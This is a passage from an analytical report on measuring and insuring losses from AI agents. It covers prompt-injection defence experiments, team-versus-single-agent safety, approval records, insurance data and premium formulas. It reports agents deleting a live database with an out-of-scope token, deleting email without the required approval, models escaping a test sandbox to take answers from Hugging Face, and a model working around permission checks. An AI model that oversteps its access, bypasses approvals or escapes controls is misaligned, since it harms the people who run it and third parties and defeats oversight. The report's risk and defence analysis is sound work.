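| Remove tools the task does not need | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
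| Filter planted instructions out of files | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Remove passwords and keys from the agent's environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Check scripts against a policy before they run | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first and third results are almost automatic, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have or leak a password that isn't there. They are good evidence for cutting permissions but weak evidence about the model. The filter, which has to recognize malicious text, did much worse. With ten runs on each side, a difference at least as large as nine versus five would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

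The cuts had little effect on how often the agent completed its task in these tests. Its success rate fell from 70% to 60% after the first change, a difference of one run, and stayed the same after the other three. Real agents have more varied work, so a company that removes a tool is more likely to need it later. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and warns against treating its rates as estimates of how common these problems are.

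### Adding limits one layer at a time

RATION comes closest to providing a curve, because Du and colleagues switched on its limits one after another. Before the agent starts a task, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as "send only to this address", "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails". It also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. The records of those tasks provide a list of the tools they normally use, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past runs stayed below.

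An ordinary program then checks every action the agent proposes. It blocks actions that break a limit from the request or use an unlisted tool. If an action would exceed an activity threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

| Limits in force | Attack success, DTap telecom tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
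| Plus limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus activity thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The agent's usefulness under attack stayed between 77% and 81% on the telecom tasks and between 55% and 64% on AgentDyn, so the limits worked without stopping the agent from doing its job.

Attack success rises from the bottom of the table to the top, as the agent gets more freedom. But the effect of each limit depends heavily on the agent's tasks. Adding limits on totals reduced successful attacks by 15% on the telecom tasks and by 59% on AgentDyn. The effect also depends on the order in which the limits are added. Du and colleagues always added the tool list third, after other limits had already stopped most attacks, and it might have had a much larger effect if it had come first. A company therefore can't assume that a limit would have the effect shown in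 the table on its own agent.

The result for totals is still useful for the invoice assistant, whose $10,000 limit in stage D applies to each payment, not to their total. Du and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline.

RATION's activity budget counts actions and text, not money, although Du and colleagues describe it as quantitative control of risk. A $10 payment and a $10,000 payment each add one to the count, unless the user's request includes a spending limit. RATION also raises the budget threshold to 1.5 times its previous level after each warning, to avoid repeatedly interrupting the agent. After five warnings, the threshold is more than seven times the original.

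RATION also helped when nobody attacked the agent. In one test, the agent requested a web page that did not exist. Without a defence, it then did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as searching places the user had not asked it to search. With RATION, it did so in none. The percentages in this test could come from as few as 12 runs, and zero unsafe runs out of 12 would not rule out a true rate of about 20%. The test still shows that an agent can exceed its authority after an ordinary error, which a prompt injection benchmark would not detect.

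### Longer tasks

Longer unsupervised runs give an agent more chances to read hostile content and more time to act on it. Du and colleagues sorted AgentDyn runs by length and found that attack success stayed low in long runs with both the RATION defence and a rival, DRIFT. Agents using RATION completed more of the long tasks than those using DRIFT.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a run's length, because a successful attack can make a run longer. When Du and colleagues compared runs of the same request with and without an attack, the attacked runs used more tool calls and more text. A better experiment would fix the length in advance, which neither Du and colleagues nor Goel did. For example, researchers could randomly give the invoice assistant batches of 10 or 1,000 invoices with the same share of hostile ones.

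### One agent or a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether several agents behave as safely as one when there is no attacker. In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs of most combinations.

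The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. They could not meet both, because treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more, and according to their task description, a missed case was fatal.

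Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, or 16 or 17 more missed cases out of 28. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, which was meant both to avoid misinformation and to attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. A company that tested a team on only one of these tasks would have learned little about how it would perform on the other.

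The researchers attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. The behaviours were less strongly linked to the gap on the news task. A language model identified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each judgement, but it also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements.

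The experiment compares one agent with a team of nine and tests no sizes in between, so it doesn't show how risk changes with each added agent. The team also had a manager and narrow individual assignments, so some of the gap may come from how the work was divided rather than from the number of agents. And because the two goals conflict, a team that missed more cases also spent less. The gap shows that teams traded one goal against the other differently, in this case in a way almost any hospital would reject.

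### Approval by reviewers

Most companies would want to measure human approval, but none of these experiments includes a human approver. Goel rates approval as the safest of six protections and the one that reduces autonomy most, but this rating is a judgement. Goel also says that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention.

Srinivasan and colleagues did test approval by other agents. In six versions of the team, a coder could not finish work until a reviewer had accepted it. The reviewers were either separate agents, the other coders or the manager, and in half of the versions they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap between the team and a single agent.

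Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. With this combination, teams matched a single agent on the sepsis task for all five models. Results on the news task were similar, except that teams using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below a single agent.

The reviewers in this experiment were AI systems checking software, so the result may not apply to a person who approves payments. But like those reviewers, the approver at stage C checks one piece of the work without seeing what the assistant changed elsewhere. The experiment is some reason to show the approver the supplier's recent record changes along with the invoice, and to let the approver undo those changes.

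Agents also have to be unable to bypass approval. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks or started other agents with the checks turned off. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

Moving from stage C to stage D changes both the approval and the payment limit, and none of these experiments directly tests either change. A company could test them itself with four versions of the assistant: a limit of $1,000 or $10,000, each with and without approval. If all four received the same 1,000 realistic invoices, some of them hostile, the company could separate the effect of the approver from that of the limit. It would also learn how many of the hostile invoices that fool the assistant also get past the approver, which is the figure it needs for its loss model.

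### Why a success rate is not a probability of loss

Even a perfectly run experiment of this kind would measure only how the assistant responds to one set of attacks. Du and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. They ran four kinds of attack on DTap's telecom tasks, including three designed to get past RATION.

| Attack | No defence | RATION |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 42.3% | 6.4% |
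| Written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| PAIR, an automated method that learns from failures | 64.5% | 12.0% |
| Search-based, also automated | 42.2% | 15.7% |

Attacks on the undefended agent succeed between 9.0% and 64.5% of the time, depending on the attack, although the agent's permissions never change. RATION is safer than no defence against all four attacks, so the ranking is reliable here. The size of the improvement depends on the attack, as RATION cut the success rate 15-fold against the handwritten attacks but less than threefold against the search-based ones. A company that multiplied its expected losses by either ratio could be badly wrong.

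Most of the attacks that beat RATION exploited the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do, which Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker could not change. When they protected the descriptions and ran the tests again, the success rate of both automated attacks fell to 1.2%. Attackers would then look for another assumption to break. The other defences in this comparison were tested with attacks designed for RATION, so their published rates probably understate how often attacks designed for them would succeed.

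Attackers also learn from success. Suppose a criminal sends ten differently worded invoices and only the tenth works. The measured success rate would be 10%, but the criminal will model the next invoice on the tenth, and its chance of success may be close to 100% until someone notices the fraud.

Researchers also choose test cases to be varied and difficult, not to match what a particular company receives. Suppose an assistant accepts 0.5% of crude false invoices and 30% of sophisticated ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an attack success rate of about 15%. If 90% of the false invoices that reach a company are crude, the real rate is about 3.5%. The test's rate would be more than four times too high for that company, but too low for one that only skilled criminals target.

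Finally, the success rate supplies only the vulnerability factor in a FAIR model, not the frequency or cost of attacks. Two companies could use the same model, with the same score on every benchmark and the same 2% success rate, and still have very different expected losses. A company that receives ten hostile invoices a year and limits payments to $500 would expect to lose at most $100 a year. One that receives 5,000 and allows payments of up to $10,000 could expect to lose up to $1 million.

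## Incidents, usage records and insurance claims from deployed agents

Insurance claims can show what attacks on agents have cost in practice, which attack success rates in laboratory tests cannot show. The clearest evidence comes from the cyber insurer Resilience, which in the first half of 2026 recorded no losses from prompt injection, exploitation of AI models or misuse of agents.

### One insurer's claims

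Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* covers claims from January 2024 to June 2026. Its customers are mid-sized and large companies with average annual revenue of $2.04 billion. The report records no losses from attacks on AI, and no claim in the latest half-year showed evidence of a fully automated attack or of a software flaw discovered by a leading AI model.

Resilience classifies losses in two ways:

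| Classification | Largest shares of losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Point of failure (how the incident began) | Social engineering 85.3%, vulnerabilities 7.0%, governance 5.4%, vendors 2.3% |
| Cause of loss (what cost money) | Extortion 73%, transfer fraud 9%, wrongful data collection 4% |

The same loss appears in both rows, so the percentages can't be added together. For example, an employee at an architecture firm installed remote-access software for a caller who pretended to work in IT security, and the attackers then demanded $2 million. The point of failure was social engineering (tricking a person), and the type of loss was extortion.

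Social engineering's share of losses grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2024, when it was 17.7%, and the first half of 2026. Resilience argues that AI has made this kind of deception more convincing, which is plausible, but the change in share exaggerates the effect. Multiplying the claim rate, the share of claims with a loss and the average loss gives total losses of about $2.6 million per 100 policies in the first period and $730,000 in the second. Social engineering therefore cost about $470,000 per 100 policies in the first period and $630,000 in the second, a rise of about a third. Its share grew much faster mainly because losses that began with vendors fell from 81.5% of the total to 2.3%, as there was no widespread vendor failure in the first half of 2026.

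Incidents in which someone believed a false message accounted for most of the money. The person who approves payments at stage C of the fictional invoice assistant might also believe one.

### What the zero can rule out

The zero makes it unlikely that manipulated agents were already a leading cause of large losses at companies like these. It is much weaker evidence that such losses are rare, partly because few claims of any kind had led to a loss. Resilience received 45.9 claims per 100 policies in the half-year, but only 3.4% of those claims, or about 1.6 per 100 policies, had a recorded loss.

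Resilience does not say how many policies there were. If there were 1,000, about 16 claims would have involved a loss. Finding no agents among 16 claims is consistent with agents causing up to 17% of such claims, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 policies, the upper limit would be about 2%.

Small losses may never appear in the data. At a company with $2 billion of revenue, a $10,000 false invoice would probably fall below the deductible. An investigator might also not attribute the loss to the agent. None of Resilience's points of failure is specific to agents, and a fraud that succeeded through the invoice assistant could count as a governance failure because the payment controls were too weak. Resilience evidently looked for AI cases, but does not explain in its description of methods how it would recognise one.

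The absence of losses also depends on what customers let their agents do. Resilience cites a Microsoft finding that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had an active agent, but that figure counts an agent that summarises documents the same way as one that pays suppliers. If few of the insured companies had reached anything like stage D, their lack of losses is weak evidence about the risk at that stage.

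Finally, claims take time to develop. A company has to notice the loss, report it and investigate the cause, and the insurer has to estimate what it will pay. Resilience (2026) announced its findings on July 30, a month after the period ended, and warns in its report that the cost of the latest claims will rise as they mature. If its customers had suffered three losses through agents, each with a 30% chance of appearing in the figures by then, there would be a 34% chance that none had appeared.

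### Four incidents

But agents have caused documented harm. Two of the best-known cases happened during the half-year that Resilience studied, and two happened after it.

**PocketOS.** In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found elsewhere in the company's files.

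PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains, according to its chief executive, Jer Crane. In TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Crane complained that the hosting company, Railway, gave its tokens "blanket permissions" and let an agent delete a volume without human confirmation. PocketOS had therefore granted permission to delete volumes without realising it. An attack-surface score based on the token's intended purpose would have missed that permission.

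PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours and at first had to use a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. The loss was therefore mainly the outage and the recovery work, much less than the first reports suggested.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages without asking her. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to Yue's account in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent shortens its record of a long conversation to make room for more.

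The loss was small, but the cause matters for any company that relies on approvals. OpenClaw had permission to delete email throughout, and only a sentence in its instructions required it to get approval first. If approval at stage C of the invoice assistant worked the same way, the assistant could start paying invoices on its own without anyone deciding to move it to stage D. A payment system that blocks each payment until a person approves it would not have this weakness.

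In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off some of its usual safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to reach the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers.

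Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later found that the models had also entered four accounts on other services. OpenAI's report does not estimate the damage in dollars, and some of that damage affected companies that had no part in the test.

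A list of the models' permissions would not have included the route they took. Removing a permission limits an agent only if the software enforcing the limit works, and a sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in that software. This is a serious problem for attack-surface metrics. But the behavior of an agent that is trying to hack, with safeguards reduced, is weak evidence of how often an invoice assistant would escape its limits.

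Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, by far the largest loss among these incidents and the hardest to attribute to AI. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), they compromised one employee's computer in June and another's in September, the second through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that store and trade cryptocurrency. They stole the money nine days later.

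Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps needed no AI, and one relied on an overly broad permission to deploy software. Neither article explains what the AI tool could do or whether it worked as an agent.

The tool's contribution to the loss could be anything from almost nothing, if the hackers could easily have reached the two developers another way, to the full $6.3 billion, if they could not. Binance has frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, so the final loss may be closer to $3.5 billion. Binance is repaying its customers.

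This decision about attribution would determine any average. Suppose an analyst has a list of 1,000 other agent incidents that cost an average of $100,000. Adding the Binance theft at its full value would raise the average to about $6.4 million. The theft also shows how long a loss can take to appear. The hackers had compromised the first computer by the end of June, but an insurer's claims for the first half of 2026 would not have included the theft.

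### Counting incidents

Two databases of AI incidents are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but their entries are difficult to count, which makes it hard to estimate how often incidents happen. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with summaries written by AI. The other database, the AI Incident Database, keeps a numbered list of incidents.

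Incident databases can disagree about whether harm occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database reports that it attempted to delete them. An analyst counting completed losses would include the event based on the OECD entry but might leave it out based on the other. First reports can also overstate the loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

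Some entries describe no loss. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a new product that might lead to losses. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes AI that prevented losses by blocking $10.53 billion in risky funds. These pages may belong in a monitor that also covers hazards, but their inclusion means the page count doesn't measure the number of losses.

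A larger problem is that the databases tend to miss incidents that get little publicity. Yue's post about her inbox received almost 10 million views, surely in part because her job is to make AI follow instructions. If the same agent had deleted an accountant's email, the incident would probably not have reached either database. Companies have even less reason to publicise a fraud when they can cover the loss themselves.

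Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from both. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear on both, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. But this assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incident databases tend to include events that made the news, which increases the overlap between them and makes the estimate too low.

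An analyst can still use the databases to choose scenarios for a FAIR model. For example, they might check what every token an agent can access actually allows it to do, as in the PocketOS case, or whether approval depends on the agent's memory, as in Yue's. The analyst needs another source for the frequency of each scenario.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, because the number of incidents rises when people use agents more. A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of actions taken, the money handled or the hours run. Suppose the world's agents had the following record (all numbers invented):

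| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken by agents | 10 million | 80 million |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share of incidents that become public | 10% | 20% |
| Public incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful incidents per million actions | 10 | 2.5 |

The number of public incidents quadruples, while the risk of each action falls by three-quarters. A company that estimated its own risk per action from news reports would conclude that it had risen.

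The best denominator depends on the kind of loss. Accidental deletions probably depend on the number of actions, and payment fraud on the number and value of payments. Hours may be better for problems that build up during a long run, such as a forgotten instruction. To apply the rate, the company has to measure its own agent's activity in the unit the analyst chose.

Model developers have the best data on agent activity. Anthropic rated nearly one million agent actions, or tool calls, for autonomy and risk. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share that appeared irreversible was 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions.

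These figures describe exposure well but do not supply a usable denominator for a loss rate. The sample gives shares of actions rather than their total number, and the study did not record which actions led to losses. Anthropic also could not link separate actions into complete tasks or see every customer safeguard. Some classifications may depend on facts outside the logs. For instance, the deletion at PocketOS looked permanent until Railway recovered the data.

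The sample also contains little of the work most relevant to an invoice assistant. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, while finance was among the fields that each made up no more than a few percent. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest, so an average over all agents would overstate how closely people supervise those doing the most complex work.

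Hours of use are another possible denominator. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. If those people were typical users, they would together use it for about 4.7 million hours a week, and one serious deletion a week among them would be a rate of about one per 4.7 million hours. To calculate the real rate, Anthropic would need to know how many such incidents the same people had.

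Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that less intervention doesn't have to mean worse results. But it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, since people may have intervened less because the agent had improved.

### What approval looks like in use

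Records of how people use approvals are more informative but discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests.

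A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A company's records could therefore show that its agents need approval even though many of them act without it.

Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, their 86% miss rate is far above the 10% assumed for the approver in the FAIR example. If the invoice approver missed 86% of the frauds that fooled the assistant, the expected loss at stage C would be $3,440 a year instead of $400.

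In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval requests with auto mode as the default. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic compared the two using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

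This is one of the few comparisons of deployed agents under different kinds of approval, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode has the higher rate of harmful sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Anthropic's percentages would then give about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto-mode sessions per 100,000, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work.

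Near misses could provide rates sooner than losses do. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using it, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website and one to shut down processes on a large scale. These are chosen examples, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Data from the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, comes closer to a rate, with at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Some of those actions may have been harmless, so a company would need to review a sample before using such a figure to estimate how often its agent attempts something dangerous.

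### Payments made by agents

The most useful record for the invoice assistant would be the rate of fraud or error in agents' payments. No such rate seems to be public, although companies are already giving agents access to money. Binance's Agent OS, launched in August 2026, lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency on a user's account. It has no built-in limit on losses, according to the OECD monitor, and leaves users to restrict how much the agent controls.

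Usage logs also lack information needed to measure losses. Anthropic found a group of agents trading cryptocurrency with high autonomy, but it could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Even with a count of the real trades, the amounts of money involved would have to come from the exchange.

Payment companies could publish dispute rates, but these could be misleading. Suppose agents make 100,000 payments worth $5 million, and customers dispute 100 payments worth $50,000. The dispute rate is 0.1% by number but 1% by value, because the disputed payments are ten times as large as the average. A finance director estimating losses would need the rate by value. Both rates would include some ordinary complaints about late deliveries and miss some frauds that nobody had noticed yet.

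Until such figures exist, the company with the invoice assistant could keep its own by recording the value of every payment, whether a person approved it, and whether it later proved wrong. If three of the first 10,000 payments were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 0.006% and 0.09%, assuming the errors were independent. That is precise enough to budget for ordinary mistakes, but not for rare frauds.

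## How insurers price, limit or exclude losses caused by agents

Insurers have little more data on agents than the companies that run them do, but they must decide whether to cover losses that agents cause and what to charge. Some now exclude losses from AI, others sell policies that explicitly cover them, and most have taken no public position.

### Exclude, cover or stay silent

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND, examines this split. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they used filings with US regulators to find insurers that exclude AI losses, and identified the silent insurers by elimination. The silent group is the largest, although one insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

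The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk, whose ISO forms supply standard wording for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add them to general liability policies, which pay when a company harms other people. The exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) caused by generative AI. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* expected many insurers to attach them when policies renewed.

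These exclusions would make little difference for the fictional invoice assistant, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. If the assistant pays a false invoice, the company loses money, but nobody is injured and no property is damaged.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies, including those that protect directors from lawsuits. It applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, and to staff training, relationships with AI vendors and public statements about AI. Hinton points out that an executive could lose cover for overstating the company's AI capabilities or for failing to disclose its use of AI.

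In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They identified a position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those 461 positions, 52.7% were claims of cover, 27.5% were silent or ambiguous, and 19.7% were exclusions.

This is compatible with RAND's account of a market mostly silent on AI, although it seems to show broader cover. Leung and colleagues chose many of the products because those products mention AI, and they counted combinations of threats and products, not policies sold. They also accepted insurers' marketing material as evidence of cover, so they describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

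### Who would pay for a false invoice?

A policy that doesn't mention AI may provide silent cover, as many did for NotPetya. Suppose the invoice assistant at stage D follows an instruction hidden in an email and pays a criminal $10,000. The company might claim on any of several policies:

- **Cyber insurance.** Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that these policies respond to triggers such as ransomware or data breaches, and typically don't cover financial losses from an AI's false statements. Leung and colleagues say it is unclear whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. The insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the assistant already had access and the criminal only sent an email.
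- **Crime insurance.** This can cover payments that criminals obtain by deception. If the wording refers to a deceived employee, the insurer could argue that the assistant isn't one.
- **Technology errors and omissions insurance.** This protects firms that supply technology. It might help the assistant's vendor if the company sued, but it is not designed for the company using the assistant.

RAND concludes that silence keeps the possibility of cover open but makes disputes more likely.

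After the NotPetya cyberattack, Lloyd's required property reinsurance to state explicitly by 2020 whether it covered or excluded cyberattacks. Leung and colleagues think insurers are moving toward explicit wording for AI too. However, AI can be harder to separate from other causes of a loss, because it may cause the loss itself, be a criminal's tool or be only incidental.

A very broad exclusion could therefore remove far more cover than an insurer intended. If accounting software uses AI to sort invoices and an employee then pays a false one, it may be unclear whether AI caused the loss. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the concern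 is reasonable.

### What the new policies charge for

Policies that name AI losses cover quite different things:

| Insurer or seller | What the cover is for | Limit or basis of the price, where public |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs below a promised level | Price rises with the volume of use |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Agent failures, including false statements and data leaks | $50 million, tied to an audit |
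| AXA XL | Poisoned training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, among others | Addition to a cyber policy |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions | Addition to a cyber policy |

Coalition's cover for fraudulent transfer instructions sounds closest to what the invoice assistant needs, but the exact wording would decide whether it applied.

None of these products has a published rate that rises when an agent gains a payment tool or no longer needs approval. Leung and colleagues write that public products do not appear to price configuration risk directly. RAND found no standalone AI policies filed in the admitted market, where state regulators review insurers' forms. Outsiders therefore can't inspect pricing formulas for these policies the way Romanosky and colleagues did for early cyber policies. Underwriters may still ask about permissions and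 adjust prices privately. Zhu proposes asking what authority an agent has, who must approve its actions and which systems it can change.

Munich Re's pricing and AIUC's audit come closest to such a rate, but they measure other things. Munich Re's price depends on exposure, so a company would pay more for twice as many tasks but not necessarily for riskier ones. AIUC's audit can screen out badly controlled agents, but it doesn't price the difference between $1,000 and $10,000 payments.

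Insurers have a strong reason to find out what permissions an agent has. Suppose four companies run the invoice assistant, one at each stage, and their expected losses are $2,000, $20,000, $25,000 and $250,000, as assumed earlier. An insurer that can't tell them apart would have to charge each one $74,250 just to cover claims. The first three would probably refuse, leaving the insurer with only the company expected to lose $250,000, a problem called adverse selection. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found hints of it. Firms that use generative AI extensively, or have already had serious incidents, tend to be more interested in insurance.

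Claims data can't yet show whether the prices are right. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any product that explicitly covers AI, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling this cover for less than two policy years. Resilience has seen no losses from agents, but its data come from ordinary cyber policies, so they don't test these prices either.

Other records mostly cover different problems. RAND found that 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, and 84% of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper matched the same threats to 3,054 incidents. Insurers' cover does not closely follow those incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, although none of the incidents involved it, and only three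 covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Model drift rarely makes the news, so its absence from the incidents doesn't prove it is harmless.

### A formula for pricing an agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed way to make premiums depend on what an agent does. It prices an episode, meaning one task that an agent performs for one customer, together with a record of the agent's actions, called a trace.

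The first step scores each action:

r = α × (w₁ × σ(β) + w₂ × γ + w₃ × δ + w₄ × ε)

- **α** is irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. A committed financial transaction gets 0.9.
- **β** is the blast radius, or how many files, records or people the action can affect. The function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.
- **γ** is uncertainty about whether the agent chose the right action.
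- **δ** is the action's timing within the task.
- **ε** is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.
- **w₁ to w₄** are weights that depend on the type of work.

Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.

The second step combines the action scores into a trace score, R. It is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score for the worst fifth of actions, so many harmless actions can't hide one dangerous one. The claim probability is then p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

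The third step calculates the expected claim:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here S is the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear, and v is a discount for losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent.

For example, suppose a hostile invoice has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss at stage D, the deductible is $2,000, the limit is $50,000, v is 0.9 and ρ is 10%. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $8,000 = $129.60. With 200 such invoices a year, the insurer expects to pay $25,920 of the company's expected $40,000 loss. At stage C each fraud costs $1,000, which is below the deductible, so the expected claim is zero even though the company loses money.

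The final step sets the premium:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes

Xu and colleagues often set θ to 0.05 and λ to 0.3. The second term is meant to pay for capital against very bad outcomes, but it can be much larger than the expected claim. If the chance of a claim is below 5%, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20 times the expected claim. The premium is then 1.05 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.05 times the expected claim, or about $914 for the hostile invoice.

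An insurer covering thousands of unrelated invoices would not need that much capital for each one, because good luck on some would offset bad luck on others. If it charged this price, its loss ratio would be about 14%, compared with 53% for US cyber insurance in 2025. The formula makes more sense if many claims could come in at once.

Xu and colleagues give a larger example, in which a coding agent repairs software and then changes a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, editing the software scores 0.081, and changing the database scores 0.621. They calculate a 22% chance of a loss and an expected loss of $6,453 on a $29,200 stake. Their premium is $12,324, or 42% of the stake, which few companies would pay to insure one task.

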